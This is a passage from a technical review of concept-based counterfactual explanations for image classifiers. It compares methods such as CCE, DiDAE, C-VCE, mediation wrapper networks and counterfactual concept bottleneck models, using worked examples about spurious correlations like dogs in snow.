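On celebrity photographs, an external classifier detected the desired attribute in 97.9% of the pictures C-VCE edited and 99.8% of those edited by L-DVCE, an earlier diffusion method. C-VCE's pictures differed from the originals by 31% less on average than L-DVCE's, and a face detector failed on 2.4% of them, compared with 3.8% for L-DVCE. L-DVCE often produced glowing teeth when asked for a smile. These results show that C-VCE can produce an attribute that a classifier recognises, but not why another classifier made an error.

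The most revealing test was adding beards to women, a combination rare in the training data. L-DVCE succeeded in 74.8% of cases, but with visible artefacts, while C-VCE succeeded in 1.3%. Oueslati and colleagues consider C-VCE's low success rate an advantage because the method keeps to combinations that are plausible according to the data.

A generator that reproduces correlations in its training data has a serious drawback for diagnosing a classifier. A developer who suspects that a network recognises dogs by snow needs pictures of dogs with and without snow. If nearly all dogs in the generator's training data are in snow, it may fail to draw a dog without snow. In the terms of Goyal and colleagues, do(beard = 1) should add a beard and change nothing else, however unusual the result.

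Editing one attribute can also change others. When the researchers set the attribute "male" to present, the model kept the person's hair length but removed makeup, because makeup correlates with gender in the data. If another classifier changed its answer for the edited image, the missing makeup could be the reason, but the explanation would mention only "male".

### Shifts that fail once they become pictures

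Bender and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between changing an embedding and changing a picture. Their method, DiDAE, searches a large set of automatically learned directions in CLIP's embedding space for those that influence a given classifier. It first fits a simple linear model in this space to imitate the classifier, then discards all directions the linear model does not use. It tests the remaining directions on each picture in two stages.

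The method first moves the embedding along a direction as far as the data allow and checks whether the imitation classifier's prediction changes. A diffusion model then renders the shifted embedding as an image, and the real classifier processes it. The change counts as verified if the real classifier's prediction changes and a new measurement confirms that the image moved in the intended direction.

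The researchers tested this on a classifier that distinguishes fireboats from lifeboats, after filtering its training data so that a water jet became a shortcut. Shifts along the water-jet direction changed the imitation's answer 444 times. Of the resulting pictures, 109 also changed the real classifier's answer, and 92 of those passed the final check. A direction automatically labelled "hertfordshire" changed the imitation's answer 309 times, the second most of any direction, but only 4 of these changes passed verification.

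Ranking by embedding shifts alone would therefore have put a nearly irrelevant direction in second place, and CCE's scores depend entirely on such shifts. But the survival rates of 21% and 1% are not estimates for CCE, because it works in the classifier's own embedding space and uses its real head. Some of the losses here may come from the imitation, and a shift that fails in the second stage may be a real influence that the diffusion model rendered poorly or could not draw.

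Rendering also lets people see what a direction does instead of relying on its name. For a classifier of railway cars, the directions labelled "bin" and "travelling" turned out to alter the body of the car. The one labelled "tracks" produced a view along a receding track.

That example also shows that an edit can change much more than the named concept. Many "tracks" edits recomposed the whole scene, often leaving no car in the picture. The classifier labelled the empty track a freight car. This mistake is a real weakness in the classifier, but comparing a picture of a car with one of an empty track does not isolate the effect of adding tracks. Bender and colleagues report that far fewer shifts survive rendering on ImageNet than on faces or simple shapes. They suspect that varied scenes force the diffusion model to jump between very different kinds of picture, but they have not tested this.

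Retraining provides more evidence. The researchers added rendered pictures to the training data in which only a spurious feature had changed, and kept the original labels. The fireboat classifier's average accuracy over pictures with and without a water jet rose from 95.5% to 98.1%. Most of the improvement came from pictures without a jet (93.4% to 98.1%), as expected if the classifier had relied on the jet. But on ImageNet, the first author decided which directions were spurious, so the result also depends on one person's judgement.

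DiDAE is much faster than SCE, a method that optimises each picture separately, but its pictures are not always more useful. The next table compares the two by the share of the remaining error that retraining removed, measured on test pictures balanced between the groups:

| Pictures | Error removed, DiDAE | Error removed, SCE | Pictures per second, DiDAE | Pictures per second, SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
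| Artificial squares | 77% | 91% | 47.8 | 0.02 |
| Faces, blond hair | 36% | 23% | 14.3 | 0.02 |
| Tissue samples, tumours | 35% | 22% | 0.35 | 0.02 |

The results for tissue samples are uncertain, because DiDAE's results varied by about 10 points between runs and SCE was run only once. On faces, SCE changed the classifier's answer more reliably than DiDAE, but often by adding masks and textures that do not look like parts of a face. Changing the image therefore does not guarantee a meaningful explanation either, since a classifier can also react to patterns that mean nothing to a person.

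Bender and colleagues say their method also accepts user-specified concept vectors. One could therefore use it to render the shift that CCE recommends for each misclassified image and run the result through the whole network. As controls, one would need to render each image without any shift, to see how many errors disappear through redrawing alone, and with shifts of the same length in random directions, to see how many disappear by chance.

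## What a change to the embedding can establish about causes

A shift in an image's embedding can change a classifier's prediction but fail to change it when the shift is rendered as an image. Whether the shift explains an error depends on what the explanation claims.

Take a photograph of a dog on a lawn and the network that saw dogs only in snow during training. The network answers "cat", and CCE gives snow a high positive score. A developer could draw five conclusions from this score, and each requires a further assumption:

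| Conclusion | Assumption it adds | What CCE contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the embedding along the snow vector raises the probability of "dog" | None | An exact calculation |
| The snow vector represents snow and little else | The example pictures with and without snow do not differ systematically in other ways | Accuracy on held-back pictures |
| Real snow in the photograph would raise the probability of "dog" | Snow would move this embedding roughly as the vector does | No direct evidence |
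| The network misclassified this photograph because it lacks snow | Nothing else accounts for the error equally well | A list of concepts that would correct the answer |
| The snowy training pictures produced the error | Training without the correlation would have prevented it | Nothing, because CCE does not examine the training data |

CCE establishes only the first conclusion by computation. In an invented two-class version of the example, the log-odds of dog over cat are −1.2, so "dog" has a probability of 0.23. Adding one unit of the snow vector raises the log-odds by 2.4 and the probability to 0.77. Anyone with the network's weights can repeat this calculation, and the vector's name doesn't affect the result.

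The accuracy check is some evidence that the vector represents snow, although the vector may also respond to other features of winter landscapes. Testing how real snow would change the model's prediction requires an edited photograph.

### Embeddings that no picture produces

If no photograph could produce the shifted embedding, it is risky to use the shift to predict the effect of real snow. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem for several methods that change a network's internal values.

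Their simplest proof concerns a class whose embeddings fill a disc. Suppose the disc has radius 1 and is centred at (0, 0), so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Combining the first number from (1, 0) with the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc, even though each number is within the observed range. The same thing can happen with any shape other than a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

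CCE's validity constraints have this gap because they check each concept separately. A photograph can show as much snow as any example picture, or as much sand, but it can hardly show that much of both.

Grant and colleagues also compared altered values with natural ones for three common ways of intervening in language models. In all three, the values differed by more than natural variation would explain. The researchers stress that this difference alone does not invalidate the methods, and they did not test CCE.

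An unnatural embedding is harmless if later layers do not respond to the unnatural part. If W is the next layer's weight matrix and we add a vector v to the embedding h such that Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so adding v has no effect. The five-class animal networks allow many such harmless changes, because at least 508 of the 512 independent directions in their embeddings don't affect the probabilities.

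The harmful case is a shift that activates a pathway real inputs never use. Grant and colleagues construct a small network with four-number embeddings and three hidden units:

unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h<sub>1</sub> + 0.25h<sub>2</sub> + 0.5h<sub>4</sub> − 0.5)

unit 2 = ReLU(h<sub>2</sub> − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(h<sub>1</sub> + h<sub>2</sub> − h<sub>3</sub> − h<sub>4</sub>)

The network adds up the three units and chooses the first class if the total is positive. Suppose we rename the two classes "dog" and "cat", and the dog on the lawn has the embedding (0, 0, 1, 0), which the network classifies as a cat. The shift, which is the average dog embedding minus the average cat embedding, is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

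| Embedding | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, first kind: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Dog, second kind: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Cat, or the dog on the lawn: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat, second kind: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog on the lawn after the shift: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The shift corrects the answer, but only through unit 3, which no natural embedding in the example activates, so the correction is no evidence of how the network normally recognises dogs. The shift is a difference of averages, which Pahde and colleagues also recommend for concept vectors, so choosing a better direction does not remove the risk of correcting an answer in this way.

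Grant and colleagues then move the shifted embedding to the nearest mixture of the two natural dog embeddings, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). The total falls to zero, which they take to confirm that the unnatural part caused the correction. But this mixture is not a natural embedding in the example either, and the activity of unit 3 is more convincing evidence.

### Linear and non-linear heads

If a network has only a single linear layer after the embedding, it has no later hidden units, so CCE cannot activate an unused pathway in it. CCE can still give a concept credit for changing the embedding in a way that no image could. In ResNet18, each of the 512 numbers in the embedding is an average of ReLU outputs and so can't be negative for any photograph, but CCE's constraints do not rule out negative values.

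Suppose one of these numbers is 0.3 for the dog on the lawn, and each unit lowers the log-odds of "dog" by 2. If the snow shift reduces the number by 0.8, to −0.5, the log-odds rise by 1.6. A real change to the photograph could reduce the number only to zero, which would raise the log-odds by 0.6. A developer could check for this by setting all negative numbers in the shifted embedding to zero and running the head again.

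The risk is greater for the skin-disease classifier because its head has 256 hidden units with a ReLU. "Removing dark skin" could raise the probability of the correct diagnosis by activating a unit that stays at zero for every real picture of that condition. Grant and colleagues suggest examining which ReLU units are active, which would be easy with 256 units, but Abid and colleagues do not report doing so.

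In a second constructed example, Grant and colleagues show that the same shift can give the intended class for some inputs but a third class for others. With a non-linear head, a shared explanation for a batch of errors may likewise correct some images and push others towards a new wrong answer, and the average loss could hide this.

Grant and colleagues keep altered values closer to natural ones by penalising their distance from the average of real values that have the desired properties. In a synthetic test with ten classes, this reduced their measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and the interventions still gave the intended result more than 99% of the time. A version of CCE could penalise the distance from the average embedding of dogs in snow, though the user would then need pictures of such dogs. The penalty would make the change less likely to activate unused pathways, but wouldn't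 rule this out.

### When the name and the effect come from different directions

The snow vector might detect snow accurately and also correct the answer, even though snow has no effect on the network's answer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how. They study activation patching in language models, a technique that replaces part of a network's internal values with the values from another input. When researchers patch along a single direction, that direction may combine two unrelated parts:

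- a disconnected part, which varies with the concept but cannot affect the output;
- a dormant part, which can affect the output but does not normally vary with the concept.

The combined direction passes both of the obvious tests. It differs between inputs with and without the concept, and changing it changes the output.

The earlier two-dimensional example of detecting and encoding directions has this structure when the log-odds equal the second number. The detecting direction gets its name from its first number, which responds to the concept, but its entire effect on the answer comes from its second number.

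CCE is less prone to this than the searches Makelov and colleagues criticise, because it learns each vector only from example pictures, whereas those searches look for directions that change the output. But CCE then selects from its 168 vectors those that correct the answer with the smallest change to the embedding, which favours any vector that happens to have a large dormant part.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling such directions illusions. They think the directions reflect how networks distribute information, and argue that the test for illusions also rejects sound directions. This test keeps only the part of a direction that the next layer responds to, and checks whether the effect remains.

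They apply it to Makelov and colleagues' own example, a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden units contain x, 0 and x, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The sound direction is (0, 0, 1), because the third unit carries the signal. Replacing that unit's value for x = 1 with its value for x = 5 changes the output from 1 to 5. The part of this direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and using only this part changes the output from 1 to 1.8, so the sound direction looks like an illusion.

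This result depends on leaving the remaining part with a length below one. The same calculation gives 2.6 for the misleading direction, which combines the first two units equally. Scaling the remaining part to length one gives 5 for both directions, although Wu and colleagues expect scaling to make the sound direction look even worse. Neither version of the test singles out the misleading direction. This supports their criticism, though for a somewhat different reason.

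Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from real language models weak. In one task, GPT-2 must choose which of two names completes a sentence. It succeeds 91.6% of the time, but patching the suspicious directions produced the intended answer in at most 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues relied instead on how far patching shifted the model's preference between the names. They do not reject patching altogether, and they show a case where further experiments confirmed the role of the direction they found.

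A simple way to test a CCE explanation involving snow is to run the example pictures with and without snow through the network and compare their average log-odds of dog over cat. If the averages are equal, the effect of the snow vector probably comes from something other than snow. A higher average for snowy pictures would support the explanation, but those pictures may also differ in other ways.

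### Sufficient and necessary changes

In the invented example, adding one unit of snow is sufficient to correct the answer but not necessary, because adding one unit of mountain also corrects it. The mountain change adds 2.0 to the log-odds and raises the probability of "dog" to 0.69.

A successful correction identifies one condition on which the error depended, and there may be many others. In the calculation on the embedding, the error would not have occurred if snow had not been missing, but the same is true of mountain. Describing the result only in terms of snow can therefore make the absence of snow sound necessary for the error.

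Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, define necessary and sufficient reasons for classifiers whose features each have a fixed list of possible values. A necessary reason is a part of the input whose replacement changes the answer, whatever the new values are. A sufficient reason is a set of new values that changes the answer.

In one example, a classifier suggests an outing based on the temperature and a friend's favourite activity. If it is freezing and the friend likes reading, the classifier suggests the cinema. Replacing reading with skiing changes the suggestion to the mountains, so skiing is a sufficient reason for the mountains. Reading is not a necessary reason for the cinema, because the classifier would also suggest the cinema for a friend who likes climbing, and the decision has no other necessary reason.

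Amgoud and Cooper find that nearly all existing counterfactual methods give sufficient reasons for individual inputs. They also prove that no method can return a necessary reason of this kind for every decision. Their definitions don't apply directly to CCE, whose scores vary continuously, but CCE also searches for sufficient changes.

In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) test both properties on the image itself. A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of pixels that preserves the answer when all other pixels are masked. For the explanation to be complete, masking only those pixels must also change the answer. Both tests run the whole network, but a heavily masked image can be as unnatural as a shifted embedding.

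For the dog on the lawn, such a test might show that the network classified the image as "cat" because of the animal's pointed ears. It could not identify missing snow as a cause, because there are no snow pixels to mask. Kelly and colleagues see a similar limitation with brain scans that a classifier labels tumour-free. For each such scan, they find a similar one that the classifier labels as showing a tumour and extract the pixel values that support this label. They then move the values in a small region of the first scan towards the extracted values until the label changes.

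This method needs no generative model, whose biases could distort the result. In tests on brain scans and skin lesions, it changed the classifier's predictions with altered images that stayed closer to the originals than those from generative methods. The altered region doesn't have to look like a disease, because the purpose is to find what changes the classifier's prediction. The region also isn't labeled with a concept, so a person still has to interpret it.

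### How many errors the missing concept can account for

The accuracy figures for the planted correlations give an estimate of how many errors adding the missing concept would correct. The network misclassified 88% of dogs without snow and 24% of dogs in snow. If 100 dogs without snow were moved into snow, and the network then performed as well on them as on the other snowy dogs, its errors would fall from 88 to 24. At least 64 errors would therefore be corrected. At most 76 could be, because the network would recognise only 76 of the dogs in snow. Adding snow would thus correct between 73% and 86% of the errors.

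The same calculation for three other scenarios gives very different results:

| Class and planted concept | Errors without concept | Errors with concept | Errors the concept would correct | CCE Precision@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, snow | 88% | 24% | 73–86% | 1.00 |
| Dog, grass | 44% | 4% | 91–100% | 0.70 |
| Cat, computer | 32% | 0% | 100% | 0.98 |
| Elephant, building | 28% | 18% | 36–100% | 1.00 |

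The figures establish only that adding a building would help with at least 36% of the misclassified elephants, while missing grass accounts for almost all errors on dogs pictured without grass. Precision@3 does not reflect this difference. The ranges assume that pictures with and without the concept are otherwise comparable. They are also based on only 50 pictures per group, so the true limits could be considerably wider.

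Even if real snow would correct the answer for the dog on the lawn, the lack of snow may not be the best explanation of the error. If a fence hides half of the dog, adding snow might compensate for the hidden half, but removing the fence would also correct the answer. Deciding which change better explains the error requires a comparison with other pictures.

The network recognised 6 of the 50 dogs without snow. Missing snow cannot explain why it failed on this dog but recognised those six, because all seven pictures lack snow, but the fence might. The lack of snow is a good explanation of why the network does worse on this dog than on a similar dog in snow. CCE compares the embedding only with a shifted version of itself, so it does not distinguish between these two questions.

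### From the network back to its training data

Showing that the snowy training pictures caused an error requires retraining the network without the correlation and with everything else unchanged. The control network in the planted-correlation experiments comes close to this, and its results are strong evidence that CCE names snow because of the training data.

For a single photograph, we can check whether the control network classifies it correctly. If it also classifies the dog on the lawn as a cat, the correlation was not needed for the error. Training also depends on chance, for example in the selection of pictures, so comparing several networks of each kind would be better. If nine out of ten control networks classified the dog correctly and only one out of ten trained on snowy dogs did, the correlation would be a convincing explanation for this error.

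Without such a comparison, conclusions about the training data can be wrong in either direction. A network can fail to learn a strong correlation, as with Goyal and colleagues' coloured bars, or learn one that nobody deliberately introduced, as the control network may have done with birds and water.

### Mediation analysis in a wrapper network

One way to strengthen causal claims about concepts is to build a network that computes its output only from named concepts. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) do this in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* with a wrapper network, which keeps the inner layers of a trained network unchanged and adds two parts. The first converts the embedding into one vector per concept. The vector's length indicates whether the concept is present, and its direction can represent how it appears. The second computes the output from these vectors alone.

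This design allows mediation analysis, a method used in economics and medicine to divide an effect among the paths through which it operates:

total effect = direct effect + Σ<sub>j</sub> (effect through concept j) + interaction.

The direct effect is zero in the wrapper because nothing bypasses the concepts. It would generally not be zero in the networks that CCE explains, because their heads can also respond to parts of the embedding that no concept vector covers.

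Rountree and colleagues train the wrapper to satisfy three main criteria:

- Necessity: if a concept is absent, replacing its vector with one that indicates presence should not change the output.
- Sufficiency: the separate contributions of the concepts that are present should add up to the correct output.
- Independence: the separate contributions of all concepts should add up to their joint effect.

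This use of "necessity" differs from the usual meaning and conflicts with the purpose of CCE. An explanation such as "add snow" requires that adding an absent concept changes the network's answer, but the necessity criterion trains the network to keep its answer the same when an absent concept is added.

The researchers tested the design on CUB-200-2011, a dataset of 200 bird species, using 112 visual attributes as concepts. For each picture, they set one concept at a time to "absent" and recorded how much the output changed. They calculated the share of these changes that came from attributes the bird has. For comparison, they used a concept bottleneck model, which predicts each concept as a single number and then uses those numbers to predict the class.

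| Model | Concept accuracy | Share of effect from present concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper network | 99.6% | 91.3% |
| Concept bottleneck model | 97.7% | 41.6% |

A model can therefore predict concepts accurately and still derive much of its answer from attributes the bird lacks. But the researchers trained neither bird model with the three criteria, so the comparison shows only the effect of the architecture. Part of the wrapper's advantage follows directly from its design, because it already gives an absent concept a vector of almost zero length, and setting that vector to zero changes very little.

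The bird test also measures only the effect of removing concepts. In a wrapper for the animal network, the snow vector of the dog on the lawn would already be close to zero, so the test would measure almost no effect from removing snow, even if the wrapper needed snow to recognise most dogs.

Two control tasks provide evidence for the training criteria. In a simulated aircraft, the criteria raised the share of the effect carried by present concepts from 88.1% to 94.5%, but in a car-racing game the share rose only from 87.5% to 89.8%. The method is also sensitive to wrong labels. In a separate aircraft test, labelling errors of 10% reduced the share from 97.3% to 71.6%, while concept accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy may therefore be good even when the explanations are seriously flawed, as it was for the mislabelled concepts in CCE's bank.

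Rountree and colleagues claim causal effects only within the wrapper. For the birds, the wrapper's new output part learns from the correct species labels, not from the original network's answers. A similar wrapper might recognise the dog on the lawn while the original network still labels it a cat. Analysing the wrapper would then describe a network that did not make the error. Even if both were wrong, it might be for different reasons.

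### Counterfactual concept bottleneck models

A developer who can still choose the architecture could use a concept bottleneck model from the start and explain that model's decisions directly. Changing a concept then means changing a number the model uses, so the developer doesn't need to learn a separate concept vector or train a model to imitate an existing network.

With a bottleneck model, a developer can also separate two sources of error that CCE mixes together. Suppose the model misclassifies the dog on the lawn as a cat. If it predicts "no muzzle" when the muzzle is clearly visible, it has failed to recognise a concept. If all its concept predictions are correct, the error is in how it derives the class from them. The developer can then change "snow" from absent to present and see whether the prediction becomes "dog".

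Dominici, Giannini and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Concept Bottleneck Models*, add a component that takes a picture and a desired class and generates a counterfactual, a second list of concepts that is similar to the picture's original list but associated with the desired class. The developer can enter the correct class of a misclassified picture, as with CCE, and get a proposal for which concepts to change.

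The researchers train this component together with the classifier, which changes how the classifier makes decisions. They tested this on artificial images in which colour correlated strongly with the class. In a standard bottleneck model, changing the colour had an average effect of 0.17, about the same as the three shapes (0.13 to 0.16). With joint training, the effect of colour fell to 0.02, while the effects of the shapes rose to between 0.18 and 0.32. Joint training can therefore reduce reliance on a spurious feature, but it produces a new model, so the improvement does not explain the old model's errors.

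On the bird pictures, 99.0% of the generated concept lists led to the requested class. Four methods that search for counterfactuals after training a standard bottleneck model had success rates between 66.2% and 95.2%. As with CCE, reaching the requested class shows only that the change is sufficient. Dominici and colleagues mention CCE as a method applied after training, but don't include it in this comparison.

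Bottleneck models require concept labels for training, and a hospital that has downloaded a finished classifier cannot convert it into a bottleneck model without training new parts. The value for one concept can also encode information about others. If the value for "muzzle" also carries information about the background, changing only the value for "snow" will not show the full effect of snow. Dominici and colleagues list such impurities among the limitations of their model, along with learned shortcuts and incomplete sets of concepts.
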